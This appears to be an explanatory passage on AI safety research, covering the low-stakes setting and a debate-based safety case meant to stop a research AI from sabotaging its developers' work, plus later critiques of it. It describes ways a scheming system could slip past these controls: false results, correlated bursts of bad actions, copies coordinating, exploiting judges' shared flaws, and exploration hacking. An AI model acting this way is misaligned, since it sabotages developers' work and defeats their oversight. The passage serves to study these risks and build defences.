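Christiano argues that low-stakes decisions can also be dangerous, although many accounts of AI risk involve a sudden, irreversible event. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change happens in small pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, the situation could still deteriorate through steps that each look harmless. In the formula, b is small and T is large. If each of the 10 billion decisions loses 0.1 and no evaluator notices, the total loss is a billion. Shah agreed that even existential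 catastrophes seem possible in such a world.

### A safety case that tolerates errors

Buhl and colleagues use the low-stakes setting in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Their sketch concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the system by debate, and the safety case rests on four claims:

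1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot do unacceptable harm at an error rate of ε.

Buhl and colleagues choose a setup that makes the fourth claim plausible. One copy of the system advises researchers but cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it would do one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The setup excludes questions that call for value judgements, which avoids disputes over what counts as a right answer.

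Their bound on the total loss is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is Christiano's goal. The second is the loss from a reward that leaves an error rate of ε′ even after successful training, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random mistakes to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters can exploit.

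The fourth claim requires an estimate of Z, the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would take. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per run and an average of ten, or 1%, are bad. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 in one run is less than one in a million. But a scheming system would not err independently. It could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, with the same average error rate. Retraining every k steps is meant to interrupt such a run, and resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent sabotage from building up over several runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate.

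They also propose a stricter check on the finished paper, under which the developers use the paper only if it passes several separate debates. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate and the debates err independently, its chance of passing five is 0.001%. But if the paper exploits a flaw that all the judges share, it may pass all five as easily as one.

In this safety case, debate evaluates every answer and action, so evaluation is not occasional in the ordinary sense. The developers need less human judgement because they use a model that simulates human judges, but they then depend on a fitted substitute for those judges. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that people's judgements have limited systematic error and that the simulation adds little of its own. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

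Another difficulty is *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Evaluating everything the system does would not reveal the strategies it avoids. Buhl and colleagues have several early ideas for detecting this but no reliable method, and they call the lack of one a major gap. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

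Later work questions both how researchers use safety cases and whether AI research is a low-stakes task. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where developers use safety cases to guide how they control hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism, since it includes training and evaluation during use. But Buhl and colleagues note that continued training could make the system more capable, so that sabotage would take fewer bad actions than the original case assumed. The developers would then have to keep revising Z.

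*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more serious problem for the low-stakes claim, which is that a very high-stakes decision may depend on research tasks that each have low stakes. Developers may use AI-written research to decide whether their next system is safe. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they study proxies, such as tests of honesty or probes of a model's internal workings. Systematic errors in this research could make the safety assessment too optimistic, and the developers might release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

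The same paper warns that an overall assessment can be wrong even when every individual result is correct, if the developers misjudge how closely the uncertainties are connected. Several tests that share a weakness, or several debates whose judges share a flaw, may give little more assurance than one.

For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest evaluating actions before the system takes them. The system would propose many candidate actions, and debate would score them while the developers could still reject them. This could prevent harm that a later evaluation could only detect. Buhl and colleagues do not think this would be enough alone, because a system could still coordinate the few harmful actions that debate fails to catch.
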